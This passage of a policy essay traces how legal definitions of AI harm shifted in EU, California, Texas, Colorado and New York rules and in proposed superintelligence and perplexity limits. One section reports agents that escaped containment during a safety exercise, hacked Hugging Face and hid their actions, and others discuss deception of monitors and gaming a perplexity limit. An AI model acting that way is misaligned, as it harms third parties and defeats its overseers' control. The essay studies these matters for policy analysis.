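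Several respondents wanted the emotion-recognition ban to cover migration. The Commission declined for the time being, because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would protect people inadequately. But those rules had not yet begun to apply, so nobody could have produced such evidence. The Omnibus then postponed the rules.

It reached a similar conclusion on addictive design and manipulative interfaces, companion apps and therapy chatbots. It reasoned that the most harmful examples might fall under the manipulation and exploitation bans, and that it would monitor the rest. For AI-assisted scams, it wants to see how national authorities interpret significant financial harm. If an authority looked only at each victim's loss, a fraudster who took €200 from each of 10,000 people might escape the ban, even though the guidelines allow authorities to consider how many people a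 system harms.

Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a ban has barely been used, and it protects companies from rules based on a few alarming news stories. It also means that people who want a ban widened need cases that can only come from enforcing it.

### Enforcement

There was little enforcement to learn from. Governments had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, a date often given as the start of enforcement. But according to the Commission's review, the rules on enforcing Article 5 applied only from 2 August 2026, and countries were still designating authorities in May 2026. The bans were therefore binding for eighteen months before regulators could use the Act's full enforcement powers. During that time, companies had to rely mainly on the guidelines and their own lawyers to interpret the bans. Even a case opened on 2 August 2026 would have been only four months old in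 early December.

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the rules can complain to a national authority, and authorities can also act on their own initiative. If the product crosses borders, the authority must tell the Commission, which follows the procedure described in the guidelines to decide whether the practice is prohibited. A user could complain in her own country, but a complaint about a chatbot sold across Europe would probably end up with the Commission, which has already published its interpretation of "purposefully" and "significant harm". The company could still ask the Court of Justice to interpret those terms differently.

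## How US states changed their definitions of AI harm

Changes to the definition are easier to trace in California than in the EU, where nobody outside the institutions can say for certain who put the word "purposefully" into the ban on manipulative AI. California's privacy agency published successive drafts of its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT), summarised the comments on them and gave reasons for its changes. The agency's rules do not ban anything, but they give people rights when a company uses ADMT, such as software that scores job applicants, to decide something important about them. The definition determines who gets those rights, much as the elements of a prohibition determine what it forbids.

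### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's definition of automated decision-making technology started out very broad. In late 2023 the agency circulated a draft that covered any system using computation to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking", according to Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*. Read literally, that could include a spreadsheet. Under the agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), which opened the formal comment period on 22 November 2024, the technology had to replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it by supplying a "key factor" in the decision. The final rules, which the agency's board adopted on 24 July 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making,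 meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement".

Suppose an employer's software scores 2,000 job applicants, and a manager reads the fifty best applications with their scores and hires five people. Under the November 2024 text, the employer would have had to notify all 2,000, because the score was a key factor. Under the final rules, it probably has no duties to the fifty if the manager knows how to interpret the scores, analyses them along with other relevant information and has the authority to overrule them. The other 1,950 have a stronger case that the rules cover them, since no human looked at their applications.

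Business groups had asked for almost exactly this change. The members of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) provide about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs. In its comment of 18 February 2025, *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), CalChamber argued that a decision a person can overturn is by definition not automated. It also argued that the 2020 ballot measure that created the agency gave the agency power over privacy, not AI, and that the draft was open to legal challenge. The table compares some of CalChamber's requests with the agency's two texts.

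| CalChamber's request | November 2024 proposal | Final rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover only decisions made without human involvement | Technology that is a "key factor" in a human decision also counts | Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules | Met |
| Drop the rules on behavioural advertising | Opt-out from advertising based on profiling, even on a company's own site | No ADMT rights over advertising | Met |
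| Drop all references to AI | A separate definition of AI, and duties for companies that train some AI systems | References removed, but ADMT that uses AI still counts | Met |
| Remove decisions about "access to" services | Included | Removed | Met |
| Drop the notice that companies must give before using ADMT | Required | Required, but companies may combine it with another notice | Mostly refused |
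| Widen the opt-out exception for security, fraud prevention and safety | Narrow exception | No exception | Refused |

The change to the rules on behavioural advertising, meaning adverts chosen from a record of what someone has done online, affected far more people than the change to the rules on hiring software. Californians could already opt out of adverts based on their activity across different companies' sites. The proposal would have extended this right to data that a company collects on its own site, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described as a dramatic difference in scope. For example, a customer who bought sleeping tablets on a pharmacy's website could have told the pharmacy to stop profiling her to advertise its own insomnia programme. The final rules left out this extension.

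The day after CalChamber filed its comment, 18 state legislators sent the agency a critical letter on the legislature's letterhead, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). CalChamber had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The lead signer, Jacqui Irwin, confirmed this, and CalChamber declined to discuss it. Anyone reading the docket would have taken the letter as the independent view of elected officials. Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the agency's board, urging it to scale back the rules, according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*.

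The California privacy agency's board narrowed the main definitions on 4 April 2025. One member, Alastair Mactaggart, said the agency was "on notice" that it would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025).

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* gives a different account. In it, the agency says it narrowed the definition of ADMT "in response to public comments" asking for one closer to other jurisdictions' rules, and to simplify implementation "at this time". It never accepted CalChamber's main argument for the change, that it lacked the legal authority for a broader definition, and it said it might revisit the issue later. The agency may have believed it had the authority but wanted to avoid years in court, or it may simply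 have preferred to start small.

This is much better evidence of influence than anything known about the EU's manipulation ban. CalChamber asked for a particular change, and within months the agency changed the binding text to match and credited comments for the change. This still does not show that CalChamber's comment was decisive. According to CalChamber itself, Mactaggart told a board meeting on 8 November 2024, two weeks before the comment period opened, that people should have no opt-out if a human is materially involved in the decision. The narrower definition therefore already had a supporter on the board.

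### What campaigners said about human review

Labour and privacy groups lost most of these arguments. In April, EPIC (2025) and other groups had written to the agency about "escalating pressure" to abandon or severely restrict the rules. When the agency published its narrower text in May, Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025) objected in *Comments of Consumer Reports* that a human reviewer is often a poor safeguard. They argued that people tend to defer to automated recommendations even when they suspect a fault, and that companies have reason to rush reviewers. They cited the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one of its systems.

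The Cigna example is weaker evidence against the final definition than Consumer Reports suggests, because a doctor who never opens the file does not "review and analyze" anything, and the decision would count as automated. In *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, Francis and Gluck (2025) think the rules set a relatively high bar for human involvement. The harder problem is proving whether a person did the review, since an employer can say that its manager analysed every score, and an applicant who received no notice has little reason to suspect otherwise.

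The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises comments on the May text and the agency's replies. Critics wanted the agency to require that reviewers have sufficient "authority, resources, and time", and some compared the new test to one that businesses had used to get round New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The agency answered that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it. On the business side, one commenter asked the agency to cover only fully automated systems, and others wanted an exemption for "search term software", which recruiters use to filter applications by keyword. The agency refused both requests, saying the rules are meant to cover software that rejects people without human involvement.

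The agency changed almost nothing after that second round. By then it had published a text that it was prepared to defend, and it used similar language to reject requests from both sides. It did make a small change that several businesses wanted, clarifying when profiling counts as ADMT, although it had said that no clarification was necessary.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower definition. Francis and Gluck note that a rule on technology that "facilitates" decisions could cover calculators and spreadsheets. To avoid this, the 2024 proposal exempted such tools unless they substantially facilitated a decision, which CalChamber fairly called circular. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog, argues that an automated decision is one that technology makes, not one that a person makes with its help. But the discrimination rules of another California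 regulator, the Civil Rights Council, cover employment systems that merely influence or support a human decision. They therefore apply to the manager who reads fifty scored applications, though the privacy rules do not.

The agency also widened the rules in one place by deleting an exception that would have let companies refuse an opt-out if they needed the technology for security, fraud prevention or safety. CalChamber had wanted a broader exception. The deletion probably matters less than it would have under the original proposal, because the opt-out now applies to far fewer uses.

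### Texas and the intent test

Legislatures do not have to answer comments or explain their amendments, so there is less evidence on state statutes. In Texas, state representative Giovanni Capriglione filed a broad AI bill, HB 1709, in late 2024. It drew on the work of legislators from several states and would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk AI, according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0*. Its ban on manipulation, worded much like the EU's Article 5, covered a system's effects as well as its objective.

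Capriglione replaced the bill in March 2025 with HB 149, which became law that June and has applied since January 2026. The new bill dropped the impact assessments for private companies and made its bans depend on intent. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* explains that companies may not develop or deploy AI in a way that "intentionally" seeks to incite people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. The ban on discrimination also requires intent, and MultiState notes that an unequal effect on a protected group is not enough to prove it. A company breaks the ban on impairing constitutional rights only if doing so was its "sole intent". Read literally, the ban would not cover a company that wanted both to impair someone's rights and to save money.

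A companion chatbot might agree with a depressed user that his family would be better off without him, because its training rewarded it for agreeing with people. The Texas ban requires intent, and the company intended only to prolong conversations, so it probably did not break the ban even if the chatbot's words helped drive the user to harm himself. This is a higher bar than even the trade association FEDMA had requested in Europe, since FEDMA would have accepted gross negligence as well as intent. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* concludes that the wording insulates companies that engage in the prohibited conduct inadvertently. The ban certainly does not cover Ana's chatbot, whose guilt trips keep her awake but do not encourage her to injure herself.

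Industry and free-market groups had attacked HB 1709 as too similar to the EU's AI Act, according to Mondaq's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Cleaned Up Out of the House*. In *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, attributes the new bill to pushback from technology lobbyists. Capriglione said that lawmakers "didn't want to be overburdensome" and were "listening to industry", according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

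The sponsor's words are good evidence that lobbying helped to replace the bill, but not that any company asked for the word "intentionally". Capriglione, a Republican, drafted the first bill before Donald Trump returned to office, and after that political change he might have moved away from a European model without much persuasion.

An intent test protects honest companies, because the maker of a general-purpose chatbot cannot guarantee that it will never, in millions of conversations, encourage someone to harm themselves. But the test protects careless companies just as well as careful ones. A duty to take reasonable precautions, like the one in the EU's ban on sexual images, would distinguish between them.

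HB 149 was broader than HB 1709 in at least one respect. As introduced, it added a ban on AI that intentionally engages in "political viewpoint discrimination", Pluribus News reported. The ban probably did not come from technology companies, which had challenged similar social media rules in Texas and Florida in court. Pluribus News also reported that Capriglione limited other parts of the bill to government use.

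### Engagement rewards in California's chatbot bills

California's SB 243 originally included the rule that would have helped Ana most. It would have required companies that run companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbots from "providing rewards to a user at unpredictable intervals" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Slot machines use unpredictable rewards because a gambler who doesn't know which pull will pay has a reason to try again. A chatbot could do the same by turning affectionate after a random number of messages.

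Under this wording, a regulator or an injured user would not have had to prove intent, an impaired decision or significant harm, the elements that make the EU's manipulation ban difficult to enforce. The company would only have had to take reasonable steps, so one that had tested its chatbot for guilt trips and trained it not to use them would have had a defence. Ana's chatbot would clearly have been a problem because its training rewarded the guilt trips.

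In July 2025, the California bill still banned engagement rewards, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243* listed the ban first among the requirements. In the 4 September version, the main duties were to tell people that they were talking to a machine, if they would otherwise be misled, and to take certain steps for users known to be minors, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243*. The Legislature's analysts recorded that lawmakers had also replaced independent audits with self-reporting, exempted smart speakers and video games, and limited the reminders every three hours to users the company knows to be minors. According to the Legislature's final *SB 243* report, the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill.

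The Assembly passed this version 59 to 1 on 10 September, and Newsom signed it in October. Because Ana is an adult who knows that her chatbot is a machine, the law does almost nothing for her beyond requiring the company to have a protocol for conversations about suicide.

Several trade associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed the bill while it contained the engagement rule. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, while CCIA reported $60,000. These sums cover many bills, not just this one. The state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and several online safety groups withdrew their support after the bill was changed, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates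 Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reported that Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, had told a committee in July about constitutional problems and conflicts with federal law that could derail it. A rule against encouraging further conversation restricts what a chatbot may say, and American courts treat such restrictions with suspicion. The rule was also broad, since a language tutor that ends a lesson with "shall we practise again tomorrow?" encourages increased usage. Lawmakers could have kept the ban on unpredictable rewards and narrowed the rest, but they removed both. When Newsom signed the bill, Padilla's office called its safeguards "critical, reasonable, and attainable" in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

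Padilla has since tried to widen the law. The 2025 text requires measures to stop chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit "visual" material. His 2026 bill, SB 300, would cover sexually explicit material of any kind, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300*. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA opposed the bill as premature.

A second 2025 bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. This standard was very different from the Texas test because it depended on what a chatbot might do, regardless of what its maker intended or whether harm had already happened. Companies would have struggled to prove that their chatbots met it, since users can foreseeably talk almost any language model into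 saying something harmful.

Bauer-Kahan told Tech Policy Press that she had never seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared that its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on such products for minors. The trade associations got the veto they wanted, but Newsom's objection follows fairly directly from the bill's words "foreseeably capable". A narrower phrase, such as "likely to", might have made the bill harder to veto.

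### Colorado's replacement of its AI Act

Colorado lawmakers passed a broad law and removed most of it before it took effect. The AI Act that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 covered high-risk AI systems used in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs and housing. It defined the harm as algorithmic discrimination, which companies were required to prevent. The legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts. Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

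Colorado's new law regulates automated decision-making technology that "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Companies will have to meet transparency and documentation requirements and respect certain consumer rights. But lawmakers removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and also dropped the impact assessments. For example, a landlord whose screening software rejects far more applicants from one ethnic group would have had a specific duty under the 2024 law to guard against this. The new law mainly requires him to be open about using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

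Companies had complained that the 2024 law was too broad, costly and unclear about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued, and a federal magistrate judge then suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, as LawFuel reported. The attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer. The Trump administration was also trying to override state AI laws.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that concerns about overregulation led to a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the changes. It counts the EU's decision to delay its AI Act among those concerns, but negotiators agreed on that delay only a week before Governor Polis signed the Colorado replacement, too late to have prompted the committee. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senate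 majority leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of" his time.

A lawsuit, federal pressure, a deadline and years of business complaints all pushed lawmakers in the same direction, so nobody can separate the effect of lobbying from the rest. The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, so lawmakers with no particular sympathy for xAI must have wanted it too.

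Colorado's new definition is wider than California's in one respect, because it covers technology that materially influences a human decision without replacing it. A landlord who considers a tenant's risk score and then refuses her would have duties under Colorado's law but not under California's ADMT rules. Colorado's change from "artificial intelligence" to ADMT may also bring in simpler scoring software that is not usually called AI.

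The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Companies and campaigners who could not change the statute can try to influence those rules.

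## Definitions of catastrophe, loss of control and large-scale manipulation

The Texas and Colorado laws address harms that chatbots and scoring software already cause. Other laws cover harms on a scale that no AI system has yet caused, such as helping somebody build a weapon that kills thousands of people, or escaping the control of the company that runs it. Preventing these harms is a central aim of AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

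Almost all of these laws require companies to write plans, publish them and report accidents, and very few forbid anything. A company that falls outside the definition of a catastrophe therefore mostly avoids paperwork, since it could usually have sold its product anyway. But legislators copy definitions from one another, so wording that seemed harmless in a disclosure law can end up in a ban.

### Catastrophe in California and New York

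California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, came closest to a ban. Under an early version, developers would have had to consider whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, according to a California State Senate analysis. These capabilities included enabling weapons that cause mass casualties and autonomously causing $500 million of damage through conduct that would be criminal if a human did it.

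Few developers could ever rule out a possibility, so lawmakers softened the standard. The bill the Assembly passed in August 2024 required "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, as Fortune (2024) reported, and a means of shutting a model down. It still banned developers from putting a model to commercial or public use if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, according to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

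In July 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked lawmakers not to let the state penalise companies before any harm had occurred, and the lawmakers largely agreed. Wiener said the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns. His statement is better evidence of influence than exists for most changes to the EU's manipulation ban. OpenAI opposed the bill anyway and called for federal rules. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

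Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. The non-profit Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047, called it the "weaker sequel". New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

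| Law | Size of the harm | Evading human control as a cause of catastrophe | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed 2024, vetoed | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | Not named, but autonomous crimes count | Take reasonable care, keep a means of shutdown, do not use models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Named | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
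| RAISE Act, as passed 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | Not named, but autonomous crimes count | Follow a safety plan, do not deploy models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Named | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |

New York's amendments widened the definition. They lowered the threshold from 100 people, the original figure according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, to more than 50, and added an explicit mention of evading control.

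Two other changes narrowed the definition. The harm must now come from a single incident, and help with a weapon counts only if it is "expert-level", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If criminals used a model to run 100,000 separate frauds that cost their victims $20,000 each, the $2 billion total could have met the original threshold. Under the amended law, the model's developer could argue that no single fraud came close to $1 billion.

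The amendments to New York's RAISE Act changed the duties far more than the definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the text with text from California's law. They also removed the ban on deploying dangerous models, and MultiState notes that the final law, unlike earlier drafts, has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections. JD Supra reported that the maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies that the main duties cover, which take in $500 million a year. EU fines for prohibited practices can reach 7% of annual revenue.

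Safety groups therefore got a somewhat wider definition of catastrophe in a much weaker law. Using one definition in both states is sensible, since requiring a company to prepare two sets of documents would not improve safety. But New York could have adopted California's definition and kept its own ban.

California's lawmakers had made a similar trade over shutdown requirements. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a model. Under an earlier draft of SB 53, they would only have had to disclose whether they could, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments limited the main duties to developers with annual revenue above $100 million, to spare smaller startups. The final law raised this to $500 million.

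### When a model evades control

SB 53 includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways a catastrophe can occur, according to the California State Assembly. Alignment researchers would recognise the phrase, but the definition covers such evasion only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model copied itself to an outside server and did nothing there, it would have escaped, but its developer could still dispute whether the risk was material.

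The rules on reporting accidents are more sensitive. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the amended RAISE Act requires a company to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The company must also report a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

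A 2026 case is a useful test of this wording. More than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to complete their assignment. They also tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to each other that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

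According to the reports, nobody was physically hurt, so the first category would not apply. The second is arguable because the agents hid their cheating, but the developer could say that this happened inside an evaluation. Critics could reply that an evaluation meant to test something else is not "designed to elicit" deception merely because deception occurs in it. The developer could also say that agents hunting for test answers do not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, although an agent that breaks into another firm for a trivial reason might do so for a serious one.

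The exception for evaluations is useful because developers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them to learn how it happens, and having to report every successful attempt would give them a reason to test less. But the exception would be dangerous if companies could stretch it to cover any misbehaviour during a test.

SB 53's wording on deception and control may not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because the law covers only frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that relying on this threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. Newsom had objected that SB 1047, as a law about large models, would miss dangerous smaller ones, but SB 53 kept the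 same threshold.

### Manipulation and control in the EU's code of practice

A voluntary code of practice explains how providers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission in several rounds between November 2024 and July 2025. Companies that do not sign it, such as Meta, must meet the Act's obligations in some other way. Signatories must always examine the risks listed in the code, but the code does not ban any conduct.

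The first draft listed loss of control and large-scale manipulation among the systemic risks, alongside large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, signatories had to assess only four risks in every case: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research became part of loss of control. Discrimination moved to a list of risks that companies only had to consider, a change that human rights groups strongly criticised.

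The description of harmful manipulation also changed. The third draft borrowed conditions from the Article 5 manipulation ban, including significant harm and a decision that people would not otherwise have taken, and added that the harm must occur on a large scale. The final code dropped those conditions and describes the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Ana's chatbot probably falls outside this description, since nobody is using it strategically to change what a population does or thinks. But the code applies to the laboratory that supplies the underlying model, whereas Article 5 does not cover a laboratory merely for supplying a model.

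The final description of loss of control is broad. It covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the possible sources include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. Unlike the American statutes, it sets no minimum number of deaths. A code that asks companies to investigate a risk can be vaguer than a ban, because anything it wrongly includes is investigated rather than prohibited.

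In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving large technology companies privileged access to the drafting of the code. Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who led the work, while most campaigners had to make their case in large online meetings and written comments. The Commission had announced these workshops at the start, explaining that the code was mainly addressed to providers and that they would also take part in the general meetings. The workshops were therefore not secret, but the Commission had in effect acknowledged that access would be unequal.

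It is harder to tell whether the access changed the text. The demotion of discrimination suited companies because it left them less to assess. However, manipulation and loss of control, the risks that are hardest for companies to measure, stayed on the compulsory list, and the final description of manipulation has fewer conditions than the third draft's. The experts may simply have thought that these risks were more specific to the most capable models, as the Act requires of systemic risks.

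### A ban that needs only one trait

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would prohibit artificial superintelligence but has not become law. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. According to Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

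"Match" is the most important word in this definition. The Associated Press paraphrased the definition as a system that exceeds human ability, which would make the ban much narrower. The summary also doesn't specify which humans a system must match. Existing chatbots may already qualify if a system need only match an average adult at a broad range of tasks, but far fewer systems would qualify if they had to match the best expert in every field.

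The bill goes further by prohibiting anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories develop now. Its best evidence is that the sponsors, when they announced the bill, said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, two of the traits the bill lists. The article also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

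The argument about present systems seems right, though it may not trouble the sponsors much. They also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, so the bill seems to cover today's most capable models on purpose. The stronger objection is that a permanent ban on a trait is a poor way to impose a temporary pause. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, makes a related point in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He can see a case for a pause, perhaps one of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

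Logically, the list of precursor traits works in the opposite way to Article 5, which a company escapes by defeating one element. Under the precursor ban, a company must show that its system lacks all six traits. Suppose that each trait appears in 20% of advanced systems and that the traits are independent. The share of systems with at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.8^6 \approx 0.74,$$

so the ban would cover about 74% of systems. If lobbyists persuaded Congress to require all six traits, the share would be 0.2⁶, or about six systems in 100,000. Real traits would overlap, since a model that is good at research is probably good at hacking too, and the gap would be smaller. Even so, the change from "any" to "all" would matter more than almost any argument about what a particular trait means.

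Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs better AI. It might attract some Republicans, but Reason points out that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it. Whoever writes the narrower bill will have to decide, among other things, whether "greatly accelerate" covers present practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Casar could argue that this use of AI is what he wants to ban, even if a company calls it a useful tool.

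### A limit measured by perplexity

A numerical measure would avoid arguments over words like "greatly". In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until people had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each step up.

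To measure perplexity, a developer gives a model text that it has not seen in training and records the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. If these probabilities are $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

$L$ is called the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a minimum score that developers agree not to go below.

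Such a limit would be clearer than any definition in the American laws. A company could compute a model's score before using it, and nobody would need to prove intent or predict a catastrophe. The limit would also apply before any harm happened. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits, in a comment quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

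Critics have mostly objected that a company could easily comply in form only. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, even though it would have infinite perplexity because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that occur.

In a milder version of the trick, a company starts with a model that has an average loss of 0.90 on a 1,000-token test, for a perplexity of about 2.5. It then trains the model to give a probability of one in a trillion to each of the ten tokens that contain a Z. Each of those tokens now adds 27.6 to the total loss instead of about 0.90, which raises the average loss to about 1.17 and the perplexity to 3.2. By this measure the model has become much worse at predicting text, and it could now pass a rule that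 prohibits perplexity below 3, but it is as capable as before for nearly every practical purpose.

Larsen and colleagues expect an auditor to spot anything this crude, but they worry about cases where it is unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have honest reasons to change its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, or to train a model on a different kind of prediction, and either change can affect the score. Nobody can define "honest perplexity" without using the sort of words that the number was supposed to replace.

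Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that companies could make the number look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply.

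Another problem with a limit based on loss is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, and not reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

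Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit could make AI less safe. Companies that cannot improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

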